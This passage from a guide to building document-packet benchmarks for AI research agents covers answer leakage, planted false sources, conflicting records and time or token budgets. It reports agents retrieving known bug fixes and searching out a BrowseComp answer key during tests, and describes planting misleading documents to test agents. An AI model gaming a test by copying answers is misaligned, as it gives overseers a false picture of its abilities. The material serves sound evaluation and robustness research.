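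To add distracting pages, the team split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected web search results for each. The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about 6 supporting documents and 76 distracting ones per question. Because the distractors came from searches on the same subject, they resemble the related but unhelpful pages that a real searcher has to reject, and are much harder to ignore than random pages would have been.

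A fixed collection also lets the builder change only the search tool. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a keyword search tool and 70.1% with a stronger one. On the live web, a difference of that size could be mistaken for a difference between models.

Researchers still use such collections. *CORE* (2026) tested agents on this one, on a 2023 snapshot of about 6 million Wikipedia articles, and on a web collection assembled independently of the questions. When a collection is assembled independently, nobody chooses the distracting pages with a question in mind, but the test's builder then has to check that the collection contains the evidence.

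### How answers leak

An agent searching the open web may find the answer key instead of the evidence. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with medical exam questions. It distinguished search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that contained both the question and the answer. Only the pages with answers consistently helped the agents. The researchers estimated that leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

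Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from one exam set, but it scored 97% without web search and only slightly higher, 99%, with it. Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu, a research agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a different test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

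The effect can be much larger in software repair, where the tasks come from public projects whose developers have already fixed the bug. In June 2026, by the dating in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history. Cursor then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the test again. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports the results:

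| Model | Score with access | Score without access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.8 Max originally scored 87.1, and 63% of that, about 55 points, came from copied fixes. When it couldn't copy, its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have fixed most of those bugs itself. Dan and colleagues saw much the same with a frontier model that had copied solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Counting copied answers therefore exaggerates how much leakage raised a score.

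Leakage still distorts comparisons, because models differ in how much they copy. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's rerun. On a related test, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points with access and by 6 without it, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Cursor has an interest here because it promotes its own benchmark, which uses private code, but Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Random variation between runs is also unlikely to explain losses this big. In a separate repair of SWE-bench Pro that Dan and colleagues describe, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

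Encoding the answers may not be enough to protect them. According to MIRI, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp and searched for the answer key. It recovered the key twice and failed sixteen times.

An agent without web access may still answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave models BrowseComp questions without tools, and the best model got 44.5% right within four attempts. The paper then introduced 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, and every model scored below 2% on them without tools. Recent facts no longer prevent answers from memory once newer models have trained on them. For a closed packet, inventing facts takes less work than finding recent ones, and a trial run without the documents will show whether the agent can answer anyway.

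For the supplier task, the best choice is a closed packet with no internet access. Dan and colleagues let the agent's computer connect only to the model itself, and also turned off web tools that ran outside that computer. The builder should keep the gold answer and rubric out of any folder the agent can open, and check that file names don't give anything away, as "dashboard_decoy" would. Open access makes sense when searching the web is part of the ability being tested, as Jain also argues, but someone then has to read the logs to see which answers the agent found ready-made.

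### Mapping the files a task needs

A builder can keep track of the necessary files by hand in a packet of ten, but a file dependency graph helps when the collection has thousands. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made one for each of 388 office tasks in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*. Each graph contains the smallest set of files an agent needs to do the task correctly, with links showing how the files relate. A link might join a chart in a presentation to the spreadsheet behind it, or a final report to its earlier draft.

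The tasks use the simulated computer files of five workers, including a logistics manager and a researcher. For each worker, a model generated a tree of folders, some of them redundant or badly named. A program filled the folders with public papers, code and spreadsheets, and a model wrote emails and meeting notes that referred to these files. Experts checked that the result was plausible. There are 20,476 files, but a task needs on average only 4.7 of them, joined by 5.1 links.

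The supplier task needs four files: the contract, purchase orders, gate log and register. The contract's definition of "on time" links it to the gate log, delivery numbers link the log to the purchase orders, and the rule about signatures links the contract to the register. The builder can draw these links as a graph to see whether the task requires combining documents. If the gate log also listed the due times, the task would no longer need the purchase orders. About a third of the Workspace-Bench tasks have two links or fewer, so a low score on those may have little to do with connecting files.

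Tang and colleagues also used the graphs to grade how agents worked. A judging agent reconstructed which files and links each agent had used, and compared them with the official graph using F1, as ADRA-Bank did for claims. Agents were better at finding the right files than at working out how those files were related. Some agents scored well on both but still produced poor work. The best agent passed about 60% of the rubric checks, compared with 80.7% for human experts who could use agents as assistants.

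This kind of grading can give a more careful agent a lower score. Suppose one agent uses only the supplier task's four required files, and another also reads the dashboard and draft amendment and explains why neither counts. If the judge includes all six files, the second agent's F1 for files is 0.8 and the first agent's is 1, even though the second wrote the better memo. It is safer to use the graph to design tasks and investigate failures than to assign marks.

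### Starting from stale or conflicting records

The draft amendment is an example of a common office problem, a record that seems to apply but doesn't. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such records. An agent gets 25 steps and uses typed commands to work with task boards, calendars, email and files that already contain unfinished, outdated or contradictory entries. A program creates each task from one of 17 templates, filling in details such as the city, recipient and date. The same template produces the instruction, the starting records, a sample solution and the checks, so that they all match. The checks examine the final state of the records, however the agent reached it.

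In one task, the agent learns of a mistake in the preparations for a product release in Seattle. It has to remove an outdated item from the task board, create the correct one and add a meeting to the calendar. Agents often added the new item without removing the old one, or the reverse. No model passed more than 17.4% of the tasks of this type. Such low scores for every model are also a reason to have a person try the tasks, in case the checks require something the instructions leave out.

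Another task requires the opposite judgment. The preparations for a New York release are correct but incomplete, and the agent must add a missing file and send an email without changing the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of these tasks and Kimi K2.5 passed 17%. The weaker models tended to make duplicates because they created things before checking what was already there. Opus 4.6 also had the best overall score, 45.3%.

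If the test includes both kinds of task, an agent can't succeed by always replacing old records or always leaving them alone. The supplier task also needs a second version, because an agent that always answered "no renewal" would get the decision right in the first. In the second version, 23 of 25 deliveries (92%) could be on time, while the dashboard shows 22 (88%) because one truck arrived earlier than scheduled. The contract then renews, but an agent that trusts the dashboard would wrongly refuse renewal.

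A template makes it easy to produce more versions and to replace any that leak. But if only the supplier's name and the dates change, the solution stays the same, and an agent that has trained on a few versions may learn to go straight to the gate log. Some versions therefore need a different reason for the conflict. For example, the gate clock could have been an hour fast for a week, with the error recorded in a maintenance note elsewhere in the packet.

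## Adding conflicts and unreliable sources

The supplier packet's dashboard and draft amendment both lead to the wrong decision. A careful reader rejects the dashboard because it uses the wrong arrival times and the amendment because it has no signatures. Whenever a builder adds a conflict, the packet also needs the information a reader would use to settle it.

### What settles a conflict

Researchers usually sort conflicts by cause. *ConflictBank* (2024) used three causes: misinformation, change over time, and words with several meanings. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) also set out how a model should respond to each type of conflict. Its dataset, CONFLICTS, pairs 458 search queries with web pages that Google found. Experts labeled each set of pages as showing no conflict, complementary answers, conflicting opinions, outdated information, or misinformation.

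Office files also contain drafts and summaries, so a packet builder needs a few more types of conflict. The table below sorts them by what settles each one, with examples from an invented packet about a museum.

| Conflict | Example | What the packet needs | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated against current | An old price list gives $12 a ticket and a newer one gives $15 | The date on which each list took effect | Use the price in force at the time in question |
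| Summary against record | A press release gives 210,000 visits, but the ticket log adds up to 190,000 | A complete log for the same period | Report the log's total and mention the discrepancy |
| Draft against signed | The draft budget has $2 million for repairs and the signed one has $1.5 million | Proof of signature, and a rule that only a signed budget counts | Use the signed figure and make clear that the other is a draft |
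| Two meanings of one term | One office counts visits, another counts people, and both call them "visitors" | Both definitions, and enough context to tell which one the reader needs | Give the figure that fits, with its definition |
| Plain falsehood | A magazine gives the wrong opening year | Evidence against the magazine, such as a dated program from opening day | Give the right year and the evidence for it |
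| Real disagreement | Two consultants disagree about whether free entry would raise income | Serious evidence on each side, and nothing that settles the matter | Set out both positions and what would decide between them |

A document can belong in two rows. The supplier dashboard, for example, is a summary that conflicts with the records because it uses a different definition of "on time".

The newest document isn't always the right one. A question about ticket income two years ago needs the old price, so the task has to name the period. The builder also has to watch for clues to a document's age other than its date. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed every publication date from the pages in CONFLICTS, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy at naming the type of conflict changed by less than a point. Models apparently recognize old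 pages from their content, including phrases such as "former" or "as of". If a packet is meant to test whether an agent checks dates, the outdated document can't contain such phrases.

Two statements can appear to conflict when both are correct. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) includes medical cases in which one diagnosis names a broad syndrome and the other names the specific pathogen causing it. The rubric should count it as a mistake if an agent reports a contradiction in such cases.

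The labeling instructions in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) allow the label "misinformation" only when the retrieved documents provide a clear basis for it. This is also a good rule for a builder to apply to plain falsehoods in a packet. Having more documents on one side isn't a clear basis, since three articles may all have copied the same press release.

Models had the most trouble in CONFLICTS when sources held conflicting opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, responded appropriately to only 36.2% of these questions, usually because it gave only one side or clearly favored one. When Cattan and colleagues told it that the opinions conflicted, the figure rose to 87.9%. So it could write a balanced answer but often failed to detect that the question called for one. It also often hedged on questions with a clear answer, so a set of packets needs both kinds of question.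 The set can also include questions that the evidence can't settle, as *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) does with its simulated office records. A good response to such a question identifies the missing evidence.

### DRNoise: one false summary

*DRNOISE* (2026) introduced the DRNoise benchmark in July 2026. In its tasks, an agent can work out the right answer from records but can also find a wrong answer in a summary. The benchmark has 100 tasks, ten for each of ten operations, such as ranking candidates, joining tables or adding up costs.

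In one task, the agent must find the supplier whose safety certification was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. The answer is Brindle Components, but no document gives it directly. The agent can find it by combining a vendor directory with certification dates and shipment records. A second set of records, from accounts payable and the gate, leads to the same answer.

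In the clean condition, these records are mixed with the background documents from BrowseComp-Plus. The noisy condition adds one document, a trade publication's review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both requirements. The question and the true records stay the same, so a large drop in accuracy must come from the added document.

Five models took the test in the same harness, with one search tool and up to 100 steps. The figures are averages of three runs.

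| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop (points) | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

Conditional deference is the share of the tasks an agent solves in the clean condition that it answers with the planted answer in the noisy condition. In one run, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks in the clean condition. With the false summary added, it gave the planted answer for 68 of them, the right answer for 12 and another wrong answer for one, so its conditional deference was 68/81, or 84.0%.

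This measure keeps weak models from looking robust. Qwen3-32B lost only 7.3 points, but it had solved just 13% of the tasks to begin with, and it switched to the planted answer on most of those. The measure is less informative for yes-or-no questions, where any wrong answer matches the planted one. Leaving those questions out barely changes the result for GPT-5.4, which still deferred to the planted answer on at least 62 of the other 71 tasks.

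The problem isn't specific to one harness. In a single run with a different research agent, MiroFlow, GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

GPT-5.4's search logs partly explain the failures. In the noisy condition, the agent found the false summary and at least one true record in every task. But it searched only 4.5 times per task, down from 7.1 in the clean condition, and found a complete set of records for only 16 tasks, down from 45. A complete set can't be strictly necessary, because the agent got 81 clean tasks right but found a complete set for only 45. It may have mixed records from the two sets.

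The agent sometimes failed even after it had found enough evidence. In one task it searched nine times, compared with five in the clean condition. It found records showing that Palisade Coatings qualified and that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. It still answered Rook Machining. In another task it stopped after two searches, before it had evidence either way. *DRNOISE* selected these cases by hand, so they don't show which failure is more common.

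GPT-5.4 could resolve most of the conflicts when it didn't have to search. Given all the records for each task at once, it answered all 100 questions correctly, and it still got 91 right when the false summary was included. Since it got only nine wrong, it must have correctly answered at least 59 of the 68 tasks that the false summary had caused it to fail while searching.

Extra instructions also helped, depending on how much they gave away:

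| Added instruction | Noisy accuracy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 84.0% |
| Check the answer against the evidence and keep searching | 28% | 69.1% |
| Check any answer from a summary against records, and rely on the records if they conflict | 67% | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two records, and follow the records if a summary conflicts | 64% | 21.0% |

The two strongest instructions nearly describe the trap, so success with them shows that an agent can follow a rule about which sources to trust, but not that it would think of the rule itself. Such a rule can be very short. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) added one sentence telling two coding agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it, and to point out each inconsistency. With that sentence, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.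 A builder has to decide whether the task includes such a rule, and should publish the exact wording with the scores.

Newer models still have trouble with a lone false source, though the evidence comes from a simpler test. Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries whose sources agreed and had a model rewrite one page to give a plausible wrong answer. Given all the pages, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation, along with 3.1% of the unaltered ones. It reported some kind of disagreement more often, in 71.9% of the altered sets but also in 25.0% of the unaltered ones. This was a labeling task, so it doesn't show how often the model would have adopted the false answer.

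### A model of stopping too early

*DRNOISE* also gives a simple mathematical model of how an agent can do perfectly without the false summary and badly with it. Suppose the agent has just found the summary and needs to get through m stages of checking to refute it. At each stage it stops with probability s and gives the false answer. It continues with probability 1 − s, so it gets through all m stages with probability (1 − s)^m. The probability that it adopts the false answer is therefore

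1 − (1 − s)^m.

With s = 0.2 and m = 3, this is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. An agent with a 20% chance of stopping at each stage therefore has about a 49% chance of stopping at one of the three stages.

| Chance of stopping at each stage | One stage | Three stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 92% |

The formula assumes that:

- the chance of stopping is the same at every stage
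- every search the agent makes completes a stage
- the agent always gives the false answer if it stops early, and never gives it after refuting it
- the budget allows for all m stages, plus the search that turned up the summary

The agent in this model stops early only if it has seen a direct answer. In the clean condition it always finishes checking and gets the task right, so clean accuracy alone can't rule out a high failure rate in the noisy condition.

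Real searches often turn up nothing useful. If each search completes a stage only with probability p, the chance of ever refuting the summary, even with an unlimited budget, is

((1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p))^m.

With s = 0.2, p = 0.5 and m = 3, this is about 30%, so the agent adopts the false answer about 70% of the time. A bigger budget wouldn't help, because the agent chose to stop.

*DRNOISE* doesn't estimate s, p or m for any real agent, and deference rates alone aren't enough to calculate them. An 80% rate could come from an agent that stops 80% of the time before a single check or from one that stops 42% of the time before each of three checks. The Rook Machining case violates the model's assumptions, because the agent had already found the refutation.

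The model is still useful for designing packets because the builder partly controls the number of stages, and adding one makes the conflict harder even if each stage is easy. In the museum packet, a single dated program refutes the magazine's opening year. Refuting the press release could take the ticket log, a list of entrances and a note on which days the museum was closed. Two packets with one false document each may therefore differ a lot in difficulty, so a builder who compares them should record how many documents it takes to refute each falsehood.

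### Which false sources persuade agents

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests which features of a false document make agents believe it. Its framework, MisKnow-Agent, creates a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. A model then writes documents that support the conclusion, attributed to institutions of high, medium or low authority and styled as research papers, blogs, news articles or social media posts. Zhu and colleagues kept only the 5,933 documents that five models with web search all judged misleading.

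They put these documents into the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent with three models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion. No report did so without a planted document, but 54.7% did on average with one. The share was only slightly higher with three documents (61.0%) or five (58.3%).

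| Feature | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Authority of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, post 37.5% |
| Position in the search results | Front 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, back 64.5% |
| When the agent received it | Before research 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

The timing of the false claim mattered most. An agent that reads the claim early may later find something that contradicts or displaces it, but if it reads the claim just before writing, it has no research left to do. In a closed packet, the agent usually chooses the order in which it opens files, so the builder can't control when the agent reads the claim but can check the log to find out.

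Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files while also searching the web, was much more sensitive to authority. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the institution had high authority and in 8% when its authority was low. It also needed more documents before adopting the conclusion, doing so in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three.

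In DRNoise's smaller test of sources, GPT-5.4's conditional deference was 84.0% when the false answer came from the trade review, 82.7% when the same answer came from an official audit report and 54.3% when it came from an anonymous forum post. The forum post was also worded more tentatively, so the source may not account for the whole difference. In both studies, weak sources persuaded agents less often, but a source didn't have to be impressive to persuade them.

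DRNoise's collection always contains records that refute the false answer. But some of MisKnow-Agent's false conclusions involve a method or event that doesn't exist, and an agent may never find a page that denies it. In those cases, the test measures whether the agent requires corroboration before it repeats a claim. To test how agents reconcile conflicting documents, a builder has to supply documents on both sides.

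Zhu and colleagues also tried two defenses on DeerFlow, which had adoption rates of 60% to 76% without them, depending on the model. An instruction to verify evidence lowered the rates to between 37% and 57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered them to between 20% and 58%. Using both defenses gave the lowest rates for two of the three models, but with the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62%, higher than with either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same pool of documents, so it could find the planted ones again and accept them as evidence.

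### Ordinary mistakes in the source files

Most errors in working files are less dramatic than an invented research paper. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) planted ordinary errors in a set of 70 consulting tasks, each with two to four files. The errors included a misnamed product line, tables in different units, footnotes that contradict the main text and dates in unusual formats. They were meant to make the tasks realistic, since real client files contain such mistakes, and to make at least one calculation go wrong for an agent that takes the first plausible number.

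In one task, a telecom company compares its call center with the best in the industry. Its calls last 6.8 minutes on average, and the headline benchmark is 5.5. A footnote in the policy file corrects the benchmark to 6.2, because the headline figure leaves out training, coaching and complex calls. The true gap is 0.6 minutes, less than half the apparent 1.3. In another task, a car-parts maker may enter the European market only through exports, a restriction that appears in a spreadsheet note. An agent that ignores the note will wrongly recommend going ahead.

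These are good examples of conflicts that a reader can settle, because the footnote gives both the correct number and the reason the other one is wrong.

A model sorted the expert graders' comments into types of failure. It found a missed trap in 10 of the 70 tasks for OpenAI's o3 deep research agent, 13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 24 for Claude Opus 4.6. These counts are rough, because they depend on whether the grader mentioned the trap. For Claude, the comments on 27 tasks also indicated that it hadn't read the files, which would have kept it from catching errors in them.

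Unlike DRNoise, this benchmark has no clean condition, so nobody can tell how many of the failed tasks the agents would have completed without the planted errors. A builder could find out by making a second copy of each packet and correcting the error, which would take little work. In the call center task, the corrected copy would have 6.2 in the headline.

### Combining ambiguity, falsehood and noise

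An earlier dataset, RAMDocs, combined several difficulties in the same question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) started from ambiguous questions, such as when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, so a good response gives both years. Each of the 500 questions has one to three valid answers, and each answer has one to three supporting documents. The researchers then added up to two documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents.

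A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no planted one. An agent that repeats everything it reads will fail because it includes the falsehood, and one that gives only the answer with the most support will fail because it leaves out the professor. The best of three models, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 32.6% with a plain prompt and 34.4% when copies of the model each represented one document and debated the answer. These models are now old, but the scoring rule still works well for packets with several right answers.

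The overall score can't show which difficulty lowered it, because the amount of each difficulty varies at random from question to question. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on 200 questions, changing only the number of false documents. Each question had two valid answers, and one document supported each answer. The plain prompt's score fell by 46% as the number of false documents rose to three.

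Part of that fall may come from questions that a reader couldn't settle either. If one document gives the player's birth year as 1963 and three similar documents give 1998, nothing in the packet shows that 1998 is wrong. A model can reject it only from memory, which a closed packet is supposed to make unnecessary. DRNoise avoids this problem because its records contradict the false summary on their own.

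### Are planted falsehoods artificial or unfair?

*Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) argues that planting misinformation introduces artificial biases into a dataset, because the method used to produce the misinformation determines which conflicts appear. In DRNoise, for example, a trade review names a supplier that "held a current safety certification and delivered all three March shipments on time", which is almost exactly the wording of the question. Real documents seldom answer a question so neatly, and a document that does will probably rank high in a search.

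Outright falsehoods may also be rare in practice. The experts who labeled CONFLICTS found misinformation in 5 of 458 cases, or about 1%, although Cattan and colleagues warn that their queries don't reflect ordinary searches. If one task in 100 contained a false document like DRNoise's, Gemini 3.5 Flash's overall accuracy would fall only from 96.3% to 95.6%. A noisy score therefore estimates how often an agent fails when such a document is present, not how often it will be wrong at work. That failure rate matters most where somebody has a motive to plant a false document or where a single confident error would do serious harm.

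*WikiContradict* (2024) collected real contradictions from Wikipedia to avoid the objection that synthetic conflicts are artificial. But its sources are equally trustworthy, so they suit questions about real disagreement better than tasks with one gold answer. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compared 282 synthetic conflicts with 27 natural ones and found them equivalent on its core measures. This gives some support for using synthetic conflicts, but the difference could still be sizable, because the paper counted gaps of up to 20 percentage points as equivalent and 27 cases is a small sample.

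The easiest way to make a packet realistic is to use mostly conflicts that arise in ordinary office work. Sediqin and Thoppanahalli (2026), in *GVD*, describe document collections where people revise, replace and re-upload policies, so that newer versions contradict older ones. In CONFLICTS, outdated information was 12 times as common as misinformation. The builder doesn't have to invent a motive or outlet for an old price list, and can still remove it to get a clean condition.

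When a packet needs a plain falsehood, the builder can keep its style from giving it away. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) uses the same prompt to generate true and false accounts, changing only the answer. In a related check, DRNoise replaced one set of records with a report that gave the true answer directly. GPT-5.4's accuracy under noise rose from 12% to 63%, which suggests that much of the false summary's influence came from being easy to use.

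DRNoise may not be a fair test when it presents its false answer as an audit report. A human assistant might reasonably trust an official audit report over a gate log, since auditors sometimes correct logs, so an agent that does the same isn't obviously careless. Two sets of records that agree are one reason to doubt the auditor, but a note explaining the auditor's mistake would be a much better one.

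Because DRNoise's direct summary is always wrong, agents could also learn to ignore every summary. In real work, such an agent would waste time rebuilding correct figures and would sometimes replace them with wrong ones. Some packets should therefore contain a correct summary and a faulty record. For example, a clerk might have entered one Saturday twice in a ticket log, and the annual report might correct the total and explain why.

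## Setting the time limit

An agent with unlimited time can rebuild every figure in the museum's annual report from the ticket log, whether or not anything looks wrong. Under a time limit, checking every figure takes time away from the rest of the task, so the agent has to decide which figures are worth checking. But a limit can also lower scores just by cutting off slow agents, and evaluators can't tell from a low score alone whether an agent chose the wrong figures to check or just worked slowly.

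### What a limit does to people

Testing specialists distinguish speed tests from power tests. In a pure speed test, the items are easy and the time is short, so the score depends on how many items a person reaches. In a power test, everyone has time to finish, so the score depends on how hard a problem the person can solve. Most timed exams combine the two.

A time limit can affect who does well. In *The LSAT, Law School Exams, and Meritocracy* (2004), William Henderson separately analyzed students' grades on in-class exams, take-home exams and papers at two law schools. Scores on the LSAT, the timed admission test for US law schools, predicted in-class grades fairly well but predicted the other two less well. College grades predicted all three about equally well. Henderson argued that the LSAT and in-class exams both reward speed. If he is right, a school that changes its time limits will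 change how its students rank, even if their knowledge of the law stays the same.

*Four Empirically Based Reasons Not to Administer Time-Limited Tests* (Morton Ann Gernsbacher, Raechel Soicher and Kathryn Becker-Blease, 2020) argues from earlier research that time limits make tests less valid, less reliable, less inclusive and less equitable. The argument is weaker for an exam meant to measure work under a deadline, as the bar exam's performance test arguably is. Even there, the 90-minute limit tests prioritizing only if examinees who pick out the right cases and skim the rest can finish. If they run out of time too, the limit mostly measures how fast people read and type.

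*VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) tested people under a time limit that was far too short for them. The benchmark has 302 web research tasks, and the annotators who wrote the reference answers generally needed one to two hours for each, including the time to record their steps. The team then gave five other people 12 minutes per task, about as long as an AI research agent took, on 50 tasks at five levels of difficulty. None of them finished a task. On average they completed 47% of the work at the easiest level, 15% at the middle level and 1% at the hardest. OpenAI's research agent, running the model o3, completed 75%, 8% and 0% at those levels.

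The team concluded that agents can do better than people who are short of time. The results on the easier tasks fit that conclusion, but the difficulty levels were based on the agents' results, so the easiest tasks are those that suit agents. The people also had only a tenth to a fifth of the time annotators usually took, so even someone who prioritized perfectly would probably not have finished.

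### Why ninety minutes is a different limit for an agent

Agents are faster than people at some parts of a task but not others, so dividing a person's 90-minute limit by a fixed number doesn't make it equally tight for an agent. Agents read a packet in seconds but wait just as long as people do for a slow program to run. They also seem to run out of improvements sooner.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with people in contests run by the programming site AtCoder. The problems have no known best solution, so contestants can keep improving their programs for days. In one contest, two agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and eventually overtook both. The agents would therefore rank above those contestants with a limit of one hour, but below them with a limit of one week.

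The size of the packet matters as much as the limit. With ten short files, an agent on a tight budget can still read everything and only has to cut back on checking. With 200 files of about 3,000 tokens each, reading everything once takes 600,000 tokens, so an agent with a budget of 200,000 tokens has to search, look at file names and decide what to skip.

### Clock time, tokens, turns or money

A builder can limit an agent's work in four units, and each favors a different kind of agent.

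| Limit on | Agents it favors | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Fast models, and agents that run several jobs at once | Busy servers and slow machines |
| Tokens | Agents that read selectively and write briefly | Models that split the same text into different numbers of tokens |
| Turns | Agents that do a lot in each turn | A single search and a long program both count as one turn |
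| Money | Cheap models, and agents that reuse stored text | Price changes and technical faults in billing |

Clock time is the easiest limit to explain, but it is the hardest to keep equal because the same model can take longer in one harness than in another. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 5 to 20 minutes for each of 60 tasks, such as sorting papers or scheduling meetings by email. The model GLM 5 took 6.2 minutes per task and scored 42.6% in the OpenClaw harness, but took 10.2 minutes and scored 31.0% in Claude Code. Ding and colleagues attribute part of such losses to runs that ran out of time before producing anything a grader could mark.

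A token limit doesn't depend on the speed of the servers, but the builder has to say which tokens count. The harness usually sends the model the whole conversation again on each turn. If an agent opens 30,000 tokens of documents at the start and then takes 20 more turns, the model processes those documents 20 more times, for another 600,000 tokens. Those repeats alone would use up a budget of 200,000 tokens by the seventh turn. Providers often store repeated text and charge less for it, so some builders leave it out of the count. Liu and colleagues include it. Both choices are reasonable, but the same budget allows much less work when repeated text counts.

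A limit on turns favors agents that do more in each turn. Agents in AutomationBench, a collection of simulated office tasks, are told that they have about 50 turns and should make several tool calls at once. An agent that follows this advice can open ten documents in a single turn, while one that opens them one at a time needs ten turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses its own runs to convert limits on turns and time into tokens. A limit of 250 turns on the software test SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens, and a limit of 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, came to about 7.3 million. These figures would change with a different model or harness.

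Buyers care about cost. On WildClawBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% at $1.29 per task and GPT-5.5 scored 58.2% at $0.63, and some buyers would give up four points to halve the cost. But costs can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent $746.55 on runs of the model GLM 5.3 because the storage of repeated text never worked, and they estimated that the same runs would otherwise have cost $168.20.

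The machine an agent works on can also be a hidden limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, varying only machine resources such as memory. The score was 6 points higher with no resource cap than with the strictest one.

The gain had two sources. Under the strictest cap, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often because a program briefly used too much memory and the system shut it down. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1% but barely changed the score, since most of the runs that no longer crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agents could now use methods that needed more resources. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set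 of standard packages. When memory was tight, they ran out before writing any code, while models that coded the mathematics themselves could continue.

A document packet needs less computing power than most coding tasks, so the effect is probably smaller. On the software-repair test SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because servers were busier at some hours. A strict clock limit would increase this variation.

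For most document tests, the best choice is a limit on tokens, with a much looser limit on clock time to stop runs that get stuck. Clock time should be the main limit only if people will be waiting for the work. The harness can log all four units, whichever one sets the limit.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Reports about AI agents often use hours to describe a task's difficulty rather than a time limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds with a given probability. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself might finish in ten minutes. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the agent can work.

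Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in both cybersecurity and software tasks. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes the estimated horizon too short. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper across the past year's models.

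Human completion times are still useful to someone building document packets. If a colleague needs 20 minutes for one packet and three hours for another, the second will probably need a larger budget. But the three-hour figure describes the packet, and a builder who copies it into the harness as the agent's limit has probably set one too long to have any effect.

### How scores change with the budget

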